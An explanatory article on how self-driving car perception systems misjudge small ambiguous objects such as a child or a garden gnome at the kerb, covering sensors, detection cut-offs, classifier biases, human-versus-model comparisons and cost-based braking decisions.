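# Child or garden gnome: how self-driving cars misjudge small ambiguous objects, and how to test for it

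## How a self-driving car turns sensor data into a decision

A self-driving car travels on public roads without a human at the controls. Many times a second, its driving system (all the hardware and software from the sensors to the brakes) detects what is around the car, estimates what will move and where, and chooses a speed and a path. Nearly everything the car encounters is ordinary traffic, but occasionally there is something small, still and ambiguous.

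Suppose a self-driving car is travelling at 30 miles an hour (48 km/h) down a residential street. About 40 metres ahead, a figure about a metre tall, in a red hat, stands still at the kerb. It could be a small child or a large garden gnome. The figure is beside the car's path, so the car will hit it only if it moves. A child might move and a gnome won't, so the car should slow down only for a child. The car could slow down or keep its speed in either case, so there are four possible outcomes.

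| | Treated as a child | Treated as a gnome |
|---|---|---|
| **It is a child** | The car slows: correct | The car drives on: a miss |
| **It is a gnome** | The car slows for nothing: a false alarm | The car drives on: correct |

A miss is a failure to detect or respond to something that mattered, and a false alarm is a response to something that required none. A miss is worse here, although braking unnecessarily can also be dangerous.

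The child and the gnome are an illustration. No recorded crash of exactly this kind has come to light, but both errors do occur. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, links false detections to "phantom braking" and warns that confusing a pedestrian with a stationary object could be catastrophic. It adds that errors like these have already appeared in real accidents.

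### What the sensors measure

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical driving system as a chain of modules, each passing its result to the next: sensing, a mapping layer that works out where the car is, perception, prediction, planning and control. The car first senses the figure at the kerb with cameras, lidar and radar, though some cars use only cameras.

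A camera records the brightness and colour of the light arriving from each direction, so it can capture a gnome's red hat or a visible face. A single image doesn't record distance. A half-metre gnome 20 metres away looks as tall as a one-metre child 40 metres away, so the software has to use other clues to tell them apart, such as where the feet meet the ground or how quickly the object grows in the image as the car approaches.

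Lidar measures distance directly by timing reflected laser pulses. The echo from something 30 metres away comes back after about 200 billionths of a second. The echoes form a cloud of points in space, which gives the figure's size without guessing its distance. If the beams are 0.2 degrees apart in both directions, a figure one metre tall and 30 centimetres wide catches fewer than thirty points at 30 metres and about seven at 60. These are enough to show its rough height and its position relative to the kerb, but far too few to make out a face. They also show that something solid occupies the space, and engineers call detecting this without identifying the object class-agnostic detection.

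Radar also measures distance, using radio waves. It measures how fast an object is approaching or receding by the shift in the echo's frequency. It gives only a coarse shape. Speed is what radar measures best, but it doesn't help distinguish a child from a gnome until the child starts to run.

Every sensor works poorly in some conditions. Vassilev and colleagues note that water droplets interfere with lidar in heavy rain and that sun glare overexposes cameras, which is one reason to combine several kinds of sensor. In their experiments on camera-based detection of stop signs, fog and low sun reduced performance the most, and performance fell as the sign got further away. Garden gnomes are much less standardized than stop signs, and detectors do worse on objects that were rare in their training data.

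### Detection and the confidence cut-off

Detection means registering that something is at a certain place, and classification means assigning it to a category such as pedestrian, vehicle or unknown. Many camera detectors do both in one pass. The network puts a box around part of the image and gives it a category and a confidence score between 0 and 1, such as "pedestrian, 0.55". This score is not necessarily a probability. Of all the pedestrian boxes that score 0.55, the share that really hold a pedestrian may be well above or well below 55 per cent.

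A detector produces many low-scoring boxes, most of them worthless, so engineers discard any that score below a cut-off. Vassilev and colleagues used a cut-off of 0.20 and set any lower stop-sign score to zero. Every later stage that relies on that detector then treats a figure that scored 0.19 the same as an empty stretch of pavement.

Setting the cut-off means trading the risk of not slowing for a child against the risk of slowing for a gnome. Suppose a car passes ten figures at ten kerbs, with invented scores for "pedestrian". The five children score 0.91, 0.74, 0.55, 0.31 and 0.16. The five gnomes score 0.62, 0.35, 0.22, 0.11 and 0.04. The car slows for every figure that scores at or above the cut-off.

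| Cut-off | Children missed (of 5) | False alarms for gnomes (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.30 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 4 |

Each step down the table detects one more child, but detecting the last child also means mistaking two more gnomes for children. No cut-off gets all ten objects right, because the gnome at 0.62 scores higher than three of the children, and only a better detector or a closer look can change that order. The table also makes low cut-offs look better than they would on a real street, because it has as many children as gnomes. A real street has far more posts, bins and ornaments than small children standing at the kerb, so a cut-off that produces four false alarms here could make a real car brake needlessly throughout the day.

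Vassilev and colleagues also use a threshold as a pass mark. They ran five detectors together, averaged the scores, and checked whether the average reached a required level while the car still had room to stop. They write that a fast car needs a much higher level than a slow warehouse robot. The fast car's detectors therefore have to score the sign highly while it is still far away. This requirement does not mean that a fast car should discard more boxes, and it does not change the trade-off in the table.

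### From a category to a speed

Tracking links the detections of one object over time, which gives its speed and direction. It also reduces the effect of the cut-off a little, because a figure that scores 0.18 in one frame may score 0.30 in the next, and a tracker can keep the object through a frame where it was missed. Tracking does little to identify the figure at the kerb, because its position stays the same and its speed is zero, as they would for a gnome or a child standing still.

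The category starts to matter at the next stage, prediction, which estimates where an object will be over the next few seconds. For a "pedestrian, standing", a prediction module can produce several futures, including one where the pedestrian steps into the road, but for a "static object" it will normally produce only one, where the object stays still. Misclassifying an object at the kerb therefore leads to a wrong forecast, even if the car measured its position and speed correctly.

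Classifying an object correctly does not make its movement easy to predict. According to Tech Brew, Ed Olson, chief executive of the self-driving company May Mobility, thinks that general-purpose vision software handles odd-looking objects fairly well, but that cases that require reasoning about human behaviour are trickier. If Olson is right, predicting what a child will do is harder for the car than recognising the child.

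The planner chooses the car's speed and path. According to *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026), it uses the predicted paths of other road users, the car's own location and the map to produce a series of points for the car to pass through at set times. Control software turns these points into steering, throttle and braking. The planner's inputs don't include the camera image, so in a strictly modular system it can't use the image to check whether an object labelled "static object" is a child.

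It also has little time. Vassilev and colleagues calculate the stopping distance, in metres, as the distance covered before the brakes act plus the distance covered while they act:

stopping distance = (s × r) / 3.6 + s² / (250 × f)

Here s is the speed in km/h, r is the reaction time in seconds and f is the friction between tyre and road. At 30 miles an hour with a reaction time of one second, a little longer than the averages they cite for automated cars, the formula gives a stopping distance of about 26 metres on dry asphalt (f = 0.75) and 51 metres on wet (f = 0.25). If the figure is 40 metres ahead, the car can stop before reaching it on a dry road but not on a wet one.

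If the car has already slowed to 30 km/h on the dry road, the same formula gives a stopping distance of 13 metres, half the earlier distance. Because slowing early makes this much difference, the planner usually has to decide whether to slow down for a motionless figure at the kerb, and seldom whether to stop completely.

### End-to-end systems

An end-to-end system learns to turn sensor data into a driving path, or directly into steering and acceleration, as a single task. Engineers train the whole network at once, using errors in the final output to adjust every layer, including those that process the raw image. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a common two-phase training method. The network first learns to imitate human driving recorded by a large fleet. It then trains on rare and dangerous situations, many of them simulated, with rewards for safe outcomes.

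The argument for building cars end-to-end starts with the problems of passing information between separate modules. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that engineers may tune a perception module to detection scores that have little to do with good planning, and that the simplified description it passes on can leave out information that was in the sensor data. Suppose a classifier scores the figure at the kerb 0.48 for pedestrian and 0.52 for static object. If it passes on only the higher-scoring label, the planner has no record that the figure was almost as likely to be a pedestrian. An end-to-end network could in principle use that uncertainty when setting the car's speed, and slow down somewhat.

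An end-to-end system may or may not have separate stages inside. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) describes some methods that skip the perception and prediction steps and map a camera image, a few measurements and a driving command directly to an action. Others learn object detection as a side task. Guan and colleagues find that many influential systems keep much of their internal structure. Their main example is UniAD, a research system that still contains detection, tracking and prediction but trains all of them to serve the final plan. In their view, a system is end-to-end if its parts learn together around the driving task, however many parts it has.

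In a modular system, a tester can read an output such as "pedestrian, 0.55", and an engineer can move the cut-off. An end-to-end system may allow neither. Even if it reports detections as a side task, the path it drives may not depend on them, so a correct label on the screen is weak evidence that the car will slow. The trade-off between misses and false alarms depends instead on the training data and rewards, which shape how much the network slows for an ambiguous figure. A tester can find that out only from how the car drives.

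### Who carries passengers without a driver

By late 2026, driverless cars with quite different sensors were carrying passengers. Waymo combines cameras, lidar and radar. Tesla uses only cameras and, according to Nebot and Berrio Perez, handles both perception and planning with an end-to-end network.

Waymo is the much larger of the two. It had roughly 4,000 cars in October, according to the news site Semafor, cited in Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*. It operated in 14 cities in September, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). In California, it provided 1,528,823 driverless rides in September alone and drove 33.3 million miles between July and September, according to state regulator data analysed in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). At that rate, an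 unusual object or event that its cars encounter once in a million miles would occur about 33 times a quarter in California.

Tesla's position is less clear. In mid-November it had 1,507 driverless vehicles on the Texas register and Waymo had 1,321, according to *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site IT之家. The report cautions that a registered car may not be carrying anyone yet. It also says that Tesla's Model Y taxis in Dallas have run around the clock since 11 November with no safety monitor in the driver's seat. Nationally, Waymo was still driving seven times as many miles a week as Tesla in October, according to Lambert's *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (2026). Tesla announced a total of 10 million autonomous miles in early December, but Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not establish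 whether that total includes miles driven under human supervision.

The Chinese operators are similar in size. Pony.ai had 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September and runs a fully driverless commercial service in cities including Shenzhen (Pony AI, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩*, 2026). Baidu's Apollo Go carries passengers without a driver in Shenzhen and Dubai. Its footprint covers 30 cities (杨, *百度Q3财报*, 2026), including some, such as London, where Baidu is still testing. WeRide had more than 1,800 vehicles at the end of July (虎嗅网, *小马智行2026年Q3营收2.99亿元创新高，Robotaxi收入同比增长165.4%但盈利未转正*, 2026).

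## Why unusual objects look different to a machine and to a person

A person who sees an unfamiliar garden gnome usually recognises it as an ornament at once. A detector may label the same gnome a pedestrian, and it may miss a child crouching in a dinosaur costume. Part of the explanation is how many categories the detector has and how many pixels the object covers. The rest comes from experiments that compare people with neural networks, though researchers still disagree about what some of those experiments measured.

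### A fixed list of categories

Most classifiers choose from a list of categories that engineers fixed before training. The network calculates a raw score for each category, which can be any number, and a function called softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1:

share of a category = e^(its score) / (sum of e^(score) over all categories)

Suppose the list has three entries: pedestrian, vehicle and background, where background means anything the car can ignore. The scores below are invented.

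| Figure at the kerb | Raw scores (pedestrian, vehicle, background) | Pedestrian | Vehicle | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child in a coat | 6.0, 0.0, 2.0 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Garden gnome | 1.5, −1.0, 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| Child crouching in a dinosaur costume | 0.5, −1.0, 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.69 |

The classifier has to divide its probability among the classes on its list, which has no entry for an object of unknown kind. A garden gnome belongs under "background", but it may fit "pedestrian" better if the background images used in training contained few things with a face and a hat. A child in a costume can be classified as background, so the car keeps driving.

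Softmax also hides how weak the evidence was, because its output depends only on the differences between the scores. If all three of the gnome's scores were five points lower, at −3.5, −6.0 and −4.5, its shares would still be 0.69, 0.06 and 0.25. Scores that low might have been a useful warning that the object resembled nothing in the training data, but converting them to shares removes that warning.

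Some detectors avoid this by scoring each category separately, so every score can be low at once. A raw pedestrian score of −3.5 then becomes a confidence of about 0.03. This overstates the evidence less, but a detector with a cut-off of 0.20 would discard the box and treat the strange object as background. Adding an "unknown" category helps only if its training examples resemble the next strange object the car encounters.

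*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a short list of labels can change a classifier's answers. The researchers tested image classifiers on pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the surface of another. When the networks could answer with any category they had learned, they named the shape correctly 4 per cent of the time and the surface 21 per cent. When only a short list of labels counted, the same networks scored 20 per cent for shape and 30 per cent for surface. If a network's first three guesses are rabbit, cat and dog, and the list leaves out rabbit, its answer becomes cat.

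A likeness of a person is especially hard to fit into such a list. MIT Technology Review's *This Image Is Why Self-Driving Cars Come Loaded* describes an older case from Cognata, a company that builds driving simulators, in which image-recognition software mistook pictures of cyclists on the back of a van for real cyclists. Lidar would help in that case because the back of a van is flat, but it helps less with a gnome, which is a three-dimensional likeness of a person.

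### Rare objects and rare combinations

A longer list of categories would still depend on the training examples for each one. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman defines an edge case as anything under-represented in the training data or missing from it. By this definition, something people see every day can be an edge case for a car, such as a high-visibility vest if the company collected its data away from construction zones. Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, recalls that his team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing. Its training data had apparently included neither rain nor roadworks.

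Sometimes every part of a scene is familiar and only the combination is new. Any good training set contains pedestrians, poles and stop signs. If a pedestrian is resting a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign, the car should stop, let the person cross and then go. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign round. Koopman also wonders how a detector would classify a student with a stop sign printed on a backpack. A child standing motionless among garden ornaments is a similar combination. The training data may include thousands of pictures of children and a fair number of ornaments, but none of the two together.

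Koopman doubts that collecting more data can ever be enough, because the distribution of rare events has a heavy tail. Each kind of event is very unlikely, but there are so many kinds that together they matter. If there are 10,000 kinds of odd object and a car meets each kind once in 100 million miles, it will meet an odd object of some kind every 10,000 miles on average. At Waymo's mileage in California, a fleet would have about 3,300 such encounters a quarter, but would meet any particular kind only about once in nine months.

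Those numbers are invented, and Koopman argues from engineering experience rather than from measurements of the real tail. He also counts any mistake a car makes without an equipment defect as an edge case, so the term does little to explain any single mistake. To show that a shortage of training examples caused a gnome error, an engineer would have to add gnomes to the training set and see whether the error went away. Still, the general point is hard to dispute, and it applies to children as well as ornaments, since tests on recorded images have found detectors that miss children more often than adults. Koopman adds that machine learning tends to be over-confident in edge cases, as the softmax arithmetic would lead us to expect.

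### Texture, shape and background

A 2018 experiment suggested that people rely more on shape to recognise objects than neural networks do. For *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues made 1,280 pictures in which shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They showed each picture to people for 300 milliseconds and ran the same pictures through four convolutional neural networks (CNNs), then the standard design for image recognition. All four had been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9 per cent of people's answers matched the shape, compared with 22.1 per cent for ResNet-50, a widely used network, and between 17.2 and 42.9 per cent for the other three.

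The team then retrained ResNet-50 on photographs repainted in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the category. The share of its decisions based on shape rose to 81 per cent. Because the network's design had not changed, its earlier preference for texture must have come largely from the training pictures.

A detector that relies on shape, as people do, may not be safer when the object is a garden gnome. A gnome is shaped roughly like a person but has the surface of painted concrete, so a detector that relies on texture might identify it correctly where one that relies on shape does not.

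Later work has also weakened the original finding. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) point out that the texture in the 2018 pictures covered the background as well as the object, which strengthened the texture signal. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape. Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time and measured how much of their normal accuracy each viewer kept.

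A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80 per cent of its accuracy when texture was smoothed away, so it can't have depended on texture very heavily. It kept only 28 per cent when each picture was cut into a six-by-six grid and the pieces were shuffled, which destroys small details of outline. People kept 76 per cent. The same design kept 62 per cent with a modern training recipe, and a newer network, ConvNeXtV2, kept 65. On this evidence, the older networks relied too much on small pieces of outline, and better training has closed most of the gap with people.

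Kim and colleagues also object to the shape percentage itself, because a network that recognises 8 per cent of the shapes and 2 per cent of the textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80 and 20 per cent. The scores therefore need to be read with caution, but those of later models are mostly much higher than those of 2018. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) reports 87 per cent for a very large Google image model. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024), Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues tested vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words, and found scores from about 53 to 74 per cent when the models chose from a list. By rewording the question, they could also push the score as low as 49 per cent or as high as 72. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) reports that generative models lean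 towards shape much more than traditional CNNs do. So it is no longer safe to assume that image networks in general have a strong texture bias, and a particular car's detector has to be tested to find out whether it has one.

Backgrounds can mislead a network too. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) call a rule a "shortcut" if it works on test pictures resembling the training pictures but fails when conditions change. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons. The training pictures always showed stars at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but when position no longer indicated the shape, it did no better than guessing. It had learned where stars appear but nothing useful about what they look like. An ordinary test set, drawn from the same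 source as the training data, could not have revealed this.

Objects in photographs tend to appear in particular settings, and a recognition system can learn to rely on the setting to identify the object. *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022) reproduces a 2018 result by Beery, Van Horn and Perona, in which a system labelled a cow in an alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow by the sea, its five most confident labels included water, beach and seashore, but not cow. A driving network could similarly learn that figures on lawns are ornaments and figures on pavements are people, and so mistake a child sitting on a lawn for an ornament. This is a guess, since the cow result concerns an older general-purpose system, but a tester can check it by moving the same figure from the lawn to the pavement.

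### How little data a small object provides

All of this gets harder when the object is small in the image. A camera 1,920 pixels wide with a 60-degree view has a focal length of about 1,663 pixels (960 divided by the tangent of 30 degrees), and the height of an object near the centre of the image is:

height in pixels = 1,663 × height in metres / distance in metres

A one-metre child at 60 metres and a 40-centimetre gnome at 24 metres are both 28 pixels tall. If the child is 30 centimetres wide, they fill a box of about 230 pixels in an image that may have two million. The child's head is five or six pixels high, which is too few to show a face.

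As the car approaches, the gnome and the child become easier to tell apart, because the gnome is nearer and grows faster in the image. At 30 miles an hour, the gnome is only one pixel taller than the child after a tenth of a second, but after a full second it is 63 pixels tall and the child 36. By then the car has travelled 13.4 metres and has that much less room to stop. On a wet road, stopping from this speed takes about 51 metres, so the car has to start reacting while the child is no more than 33 pixels tall.

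Lidar beams 0.2 degrees apart are 21 centimetres apart at 60 metres. At that distance, a child about a metre tall shows up as four or five lines of points, and a 40-centimetre gnome as about two. But at 24 metres, where the beams are only 8 centimetres apart, the gnome also shows up as four or five lines. Counting lines is therefore no better than counting pixels for telling the two apart. The distance that lidar measures does distinguish them, because five lines mean an object about a metre tall at 60 metres but only about 40 centimetres tall at 24 metres.

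The height estimate is rough at long range. An object hit by two lidar scan lines at 60 metres could be anywhere from 21 to 63 centimetres tall, so it could be a gnome, a bag of leaves or a crouching toddler. If a gnome is as tall as a child, even a perfect height measurement won't distinguish them.

### What people use, and where they fail

Sharper eyesight accounts for some of the human advantage. At the centre of gaze, a person with normal vision resolves detail of about a sixtieth of a degree, roughly twice as fine as the camera in this example. But people also need very little information to recognise things. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1996 experiment in which people categorised natural scenes within about 150 milliseconds. Shape is the most important single cue people use to recognise objects, according to earlier research cited in the 2018 texture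 study by Geirhos and colleagues.

People also react faster to an object in its usual setting, as Geirhos and colleagues note in their paper on shortcuts, but their accuracy drops much less than a network's when that setting is missing. A driver can use clues such as a row of other gnomes along the path or an adult reaching for the small figure's hand, but can also identify the figure without them.

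People also look for signs that something is alive and about to act. Guo and colleagues give the example of noticing a toddler edging towards the stairs before anything has gone wrong. They wrote 522 questions about pictures and videos in which the answer is implied but not shown, such as why a person has stopped running after a bus. Twenty people averaged 93.1 per cent, while the best of 25 models, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6. On the questions about intentions and social roles, it scored 46.1 per cent against 89.1 for people. The comparison somewhat favours people, because the team kept only questions whose answers all its reviewers agreed on. Even so, a gap of about 40 points is large, and drivers need this skill to predict what a child at the kerb will do next.

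Human perception also has serious faults, and the best known is inattention. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) reviews the classic experiments. People counting basketball passes fail to notice someone in a gorilla suit walking through the game. In a later version, 83 per cent of radiologists searching a chest scan for nodules failed to report a gorilla the size of a matchbox, and many had looked straight at it. A driver watching for a gap in traffic could miss a child in the same way.

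A camera detector processes the whole image in every frame, so it doesn't have this weakness. But Shin found a similar one in models that take written instructions. GPT-4o never mentioned a yellow star pasted onto the lung when asked to count pairs of ribs in chest images, but it nearly always reported the star when asked to describe everything. The effect was weaker in written driving scenarios. The effect matters for a car only if such a model does part of the driving.

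People are also mediocre judges of distance. In *FlowBench* (2026), people correctly answered 71.3 per cent of questions involving a distance threshold, while GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 85.6 per cent. The people and the model answered different subsets of the questions, so the exact difference is uncertain, but the result suggests that the human advantage doesn't extend to judging distance.

### People and models on the same kinds of picture

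*Evaluating Small Vision-Language Models on Distance-Dependent Traffic Perception* (Theodoridis, Brophy and colleagues, 2025) is the closest comparison to the kerbside problem. It tested nine vision-language models small enough to run on a car's computer, using simple questions about whether there was a pedestrian, how many there were, which way one was walking and what colour the traffic light was. Half the material came from a driving simulator and half from real street photographs, and the objects were between 5 and 50 metres away. Twenty-three people answered 62 questions each.

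People averaged 84.7 per cent and the best small models 59.4 per cent. Guessing would have scored 37 per cent. A much larger model, too big to run in a car, reached 66.1 per cent.

| Task | People | Best small model | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a pedestrian crossing? (simulated) | 95.7% | 71.5% | 50% |
| Is there a person? (real photographs) | 82.6% | 70.7% | 50% |
| Which way is the person walking? (real photographs) | 92.0% | 51.6% | 50% |
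| Which traffic sign is it? (simulated) | 82.6% | 86.4% | 20% |

The models read signs as well as people did, but they could not tell which way a person was walking, even from 5 metres. On several tasks their accuracy fell almost linearly with distance. When they failed to find a distant pedestrian they tended to answer "no", so most of their errors were misses. They almost never reported a pedestrian on an empty simulated road. Small changes in wording also affected the results. One model scored 33 points lower on the crossing question when "Are there any pedestrians" became "Do you see any pedestrians currently".

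Twenty-three people is a small sample, and Theodoridis and colleagues treat the human scores as indicative only. Some of the street photographs also had missing labels, so some correct human answers were probably marked wrong. The models led their size class in March 2025, which is a long time ago in this field.

Much stronger models still have trouble with pictures. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 tasks that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs that have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96 to 98 per cent right on a single try, but their average dropped to 85.8 per cent when a model had to be right every time, over repeated runs and close variants of the same task. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of all wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with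 text. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also found persistent visual errors. Before GPT-6 Astra joined the comparison, eight models had all failed on the same 16 per cent of its 2,876 visual questions in every run, and counting was the weakest area.

The 73 per cent is a share of the models' errors, not the rate at which they get pictures wrong, and it depends on how many of the tasks involved pictures. Kelly and colleagues also built the exam from questions that at least one of five models had already failed, and chose ones where failure would look absurd. This makes the exam useful for finding weaknesses, but its error rate is a poor guide to how often models fail on ordinary scenes.

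Neither the distance study nor Humanity's First Exam tested a deployed car or involved any braking. The models answered in words, mostly about single still pictures. A driving system follows an object over many frames, often with lidar as well, and uses detectors trained specifically on road scenes. Such a detector might find the figure at the kerb more reliably than these models, or less reliably. The distance study used ordinary pedestrians, lights and signs, with no gnomes or costumed children.

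## Defining the failure: naming an object and responding to a hazard

The people and models in those comparisons had to name things or answer questions about them, but a driving system has to choose a speed. A test that checked only labels would not show whether the system chose the right one. If the detector labels a garden gnome in the middle of the lane a pedestrian, the car stops, as it should, but the test would record an error. If the detector correctly labels a child at the kerb "pedestrian" and the car passes too fast, at 30 miles an hour, the test would record a success.

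A self-driving car needs to determine whether an object is a hazard, meaning anything that requires a change of speed or path to avoid harm, whatever its category. Whether an object is a hazard depends first on where it is.

### In the path and beside the path

An object is in the path if the car will hit it when neither changes course, and beside the path if the car will hit it only if the object moves. The car should avoid a child or a concrete gnome in its path alike. It can start braking as soon as it detects something solid there, even if it hasn't identified the object and never does. This requires class-agnostic detection that rarely misses anything, which is why *Towards 3D Objectness Learning in an Open World* (2025) treats high recall (the share of real objects that a detector finds) as essential.

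*Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes* (2025), a paper on automated trains, takes the view that machine-learned obstacle classification is not ready for licensing, and bases driving decisions only on whether an obstacle is present. It is much easier to know what is in a train's path than in a car's, because a train can't steer. The paper's test obstacles are also plain cubes with edges between 0.5 and 3 metres, and even the smallest is taller than many garden gnomes.

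In *Check Your Blind Spots*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) added hypothetical objects to the input of a braking controller and checked whether its action changed. The controller receives each object's distance, sideways extent and time to collision, but not its category. The places where an unseen object would change the action form a corridor ahead of the car. The team then ran a high-resolution detector only in that corridor and on the detections that already justified the current action. This method used about a quarter of the pixels, and its braking decision matched that of a high-resolution pass over the whole image on about 98 per cent of frames. The full pass may itself be wrong, but the result suggests that most of the image makes no difference to braking. Similarly, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors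 in Autonomous Driving*, found that 65 to 93 per cent of detection errors on two sets of road recordings fell below their thresholds for a critical error.

A figure standing at the kerb would normally be outside that corridor, so the controller would ignore it whether it was a child or a gnome. *Detecting What Matters* (Taha, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) has the same difficulty. Its detector was trained to label objects "harmful" or "harmless" according to whether they overlap a danger zone, which is about as wide as the lane and extends two seconds of travel ahead of the car, plus a margin. In simulation, the detector did fairly well on 11 kinds of object that were not in its training data, such as hay bales and mailboxes. Its average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that reflects both misses and false alarms, was 0.79 for harmful objects of familiar kinds. For unfamiliar ones it was between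 0.65 and 0.71, depending on how the team counted false detections.

But the training data labelled 16,280 pedestrians harmless and only 940 harmful, because most of them were outside the zone. A child at the kerb would be labelled harmless until they stepped into the lane. Taha and colleagues call their zone a simplified first step and accept that what the object is also matters. The zone may also be too short. At 30 miles an hour, two seconds of travel is 27 metres, which is about the stopping distance on a dry road but only half the stopping distance on a wet one.

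For objects beside the path, then, detecting occupied space is not enough. A motionless child and a gnome of the same size differ only in what they might do next, and a modular driving system bases that forecast largely on the object's category. The opposite mistake is to classify an inanimate object as something that moves. *Natural Adversaries* (2024) reports that two open-source driving systems, Apollo and Autoware, misclassify common roadside objects in some circumstances, for example labelling rubbish bins as vehicles or bicycles. A prediction module may then forecast that the bin will pull out into traffic.

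An object can enter or leave the car's path without moving. If the car starts to pull over, a figure at the kerb may now be in its path, and the car should avoid it even if it is certainly a gnome.

### What the car may drive through

Some things in a car's path are safe to hit, such as a plastic bag or steam from a manhole, which can reflect laser pulses as though it were solid. Stopping hard for either is a false alarm. Even a correct label may not be enough to determine whether an object is safe to hit, because, as Waymo (2020) points out, "road debris" covers anything from a plastic bag to a scrap of tyre or a cardboard box.

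In a Waymo patent application by Ferguson, Wendel and colleagues, the software first removes vehicles, bicycles and pedestrians from the list of detected objects. It then picks an object in the car's expected path and classifies it as drivable or not drivable, where "drivable" means that the car can go over it without being damaged. The first step protects people only if the detector has recognised them as people. If the detector has labelled a crouching child as debris, the child stays on the list, and the software then assesses whether driving over the child would damage the car.

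An object's category also affects how hard the car should brake. With a lorry close behind, it may be safer to brake moderately and bump an empty cardboard box than to make an emergency stop. For a child, the car should brake as hard as it can. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2020) scores detectors by the same reasoning, giving more weight to a missed object when the impact would be fast or the victim vulnerable.

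### When braking is worth it

The choice at the kerb can be written as a comparison of expected costs. Let p be the probability that the figure is a child, and q the probability that the car would strike a child standing there if it held its speed. Let H be the cost of hitting a child and B the cost of braking hard for nothing. If hard braking removes the risk, the car should brake when:

p × q × H > B

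Suppose H is 10,000, B is 1 and q is 0.01, so that one child in a hundred would step out at the wrong moment. The car should then brake whenever p is above 1 / (0.01 × 10,000), which is 0.01, so it should brake even for a figure that is 98 per cent likely to be a gnome.

A driving system that acts on the most likely label will often break this rule. It would drive past the child in the dinosaur costume, who scored 0.25 for pedestrian and 0.69 for background. If we treat the 0.25 as a probability, the expected loss is 25 for holding speed and 1 for braking.

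The value of q depends on where the object is. If the figure is in the path, a car that holds its speed will almost certainly hit it, so q is close to 1 and the threshold for p falls to 0.0001. Hitting a gnome also does some harm. If that harm is rated 5, holding speed is worse than braking even when p is zero, so the car should brake for any solid object without waiting to identify it. Hitting a plastic bag does almost no harm, so with these numbers the car should drive through an apparent bag only if the chance that it is a child is below one in 10,000.

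### Slowing down gently

Hard braking is rarely the only option for a figure beside the path. Suppose that slowing gently carries a penalty of 0.1 and removes 80 per cent of the risk. It then reduces the expected harm by 0.8 × p × q × H, or 80p, so it is worthwhile when p is above 0.1 / 80 = 0.00125, or one in 800. The table compares the three choices for a figure at the kerb.

| Probability of a child (p) | Hold speed | Slow gently | Brake hard | Cheapest |
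|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 1 | Hold speed |
| 0.005 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 1 | Slow gently |
| 0.02 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 1 | Slow gently |
| 0.10 | 10.00 | 2.10 | 1 | Brake hard |

If a car can only brake hard or do nothing, hard braking is the better choice above p = 0.01. If it can also slow gently, that threshold rises to 0.045, because hard braking carries a penalty 0.9 higher than gentle slowing and removes only the fifth of the risk that gentle slowing leaves.

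Researchers have built planners that work this way. When an object's type is uncertain, the planner in *Risk-averse Behavior Planning for Autonomous Driving under Uncertainty* (2018) can consider every type with a probability above zero. The planner in *Tackling Existence Probabilities of Objects with Motion Planning for Automated Urban Driving* (2020) handles objects that may not exist. It weighs reacting to the object against ignoring it, based on the probability that the object exists. This produces a smooth response without harsh braking, but only while the car still has room to stop if the object turns out to be real. In *Decision-theoretic MPC* (2023), the car detects a slow vehicle 15 metres ahead that has a 50 per cent chance of being a phantom. A conventional planner reacts as if the vehicle were certainly there, while the decision-theoretic planner gives equal weight to braking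 and driving straight on.

Slowing gently also gives the car time to get a better look. *Resolving uncertainty on the fly* (2023) models a driver passing a parked bus that may hide a pedestrian. The simulated driver slows down, then returns to its preferred speed once it can see that nobody is there.

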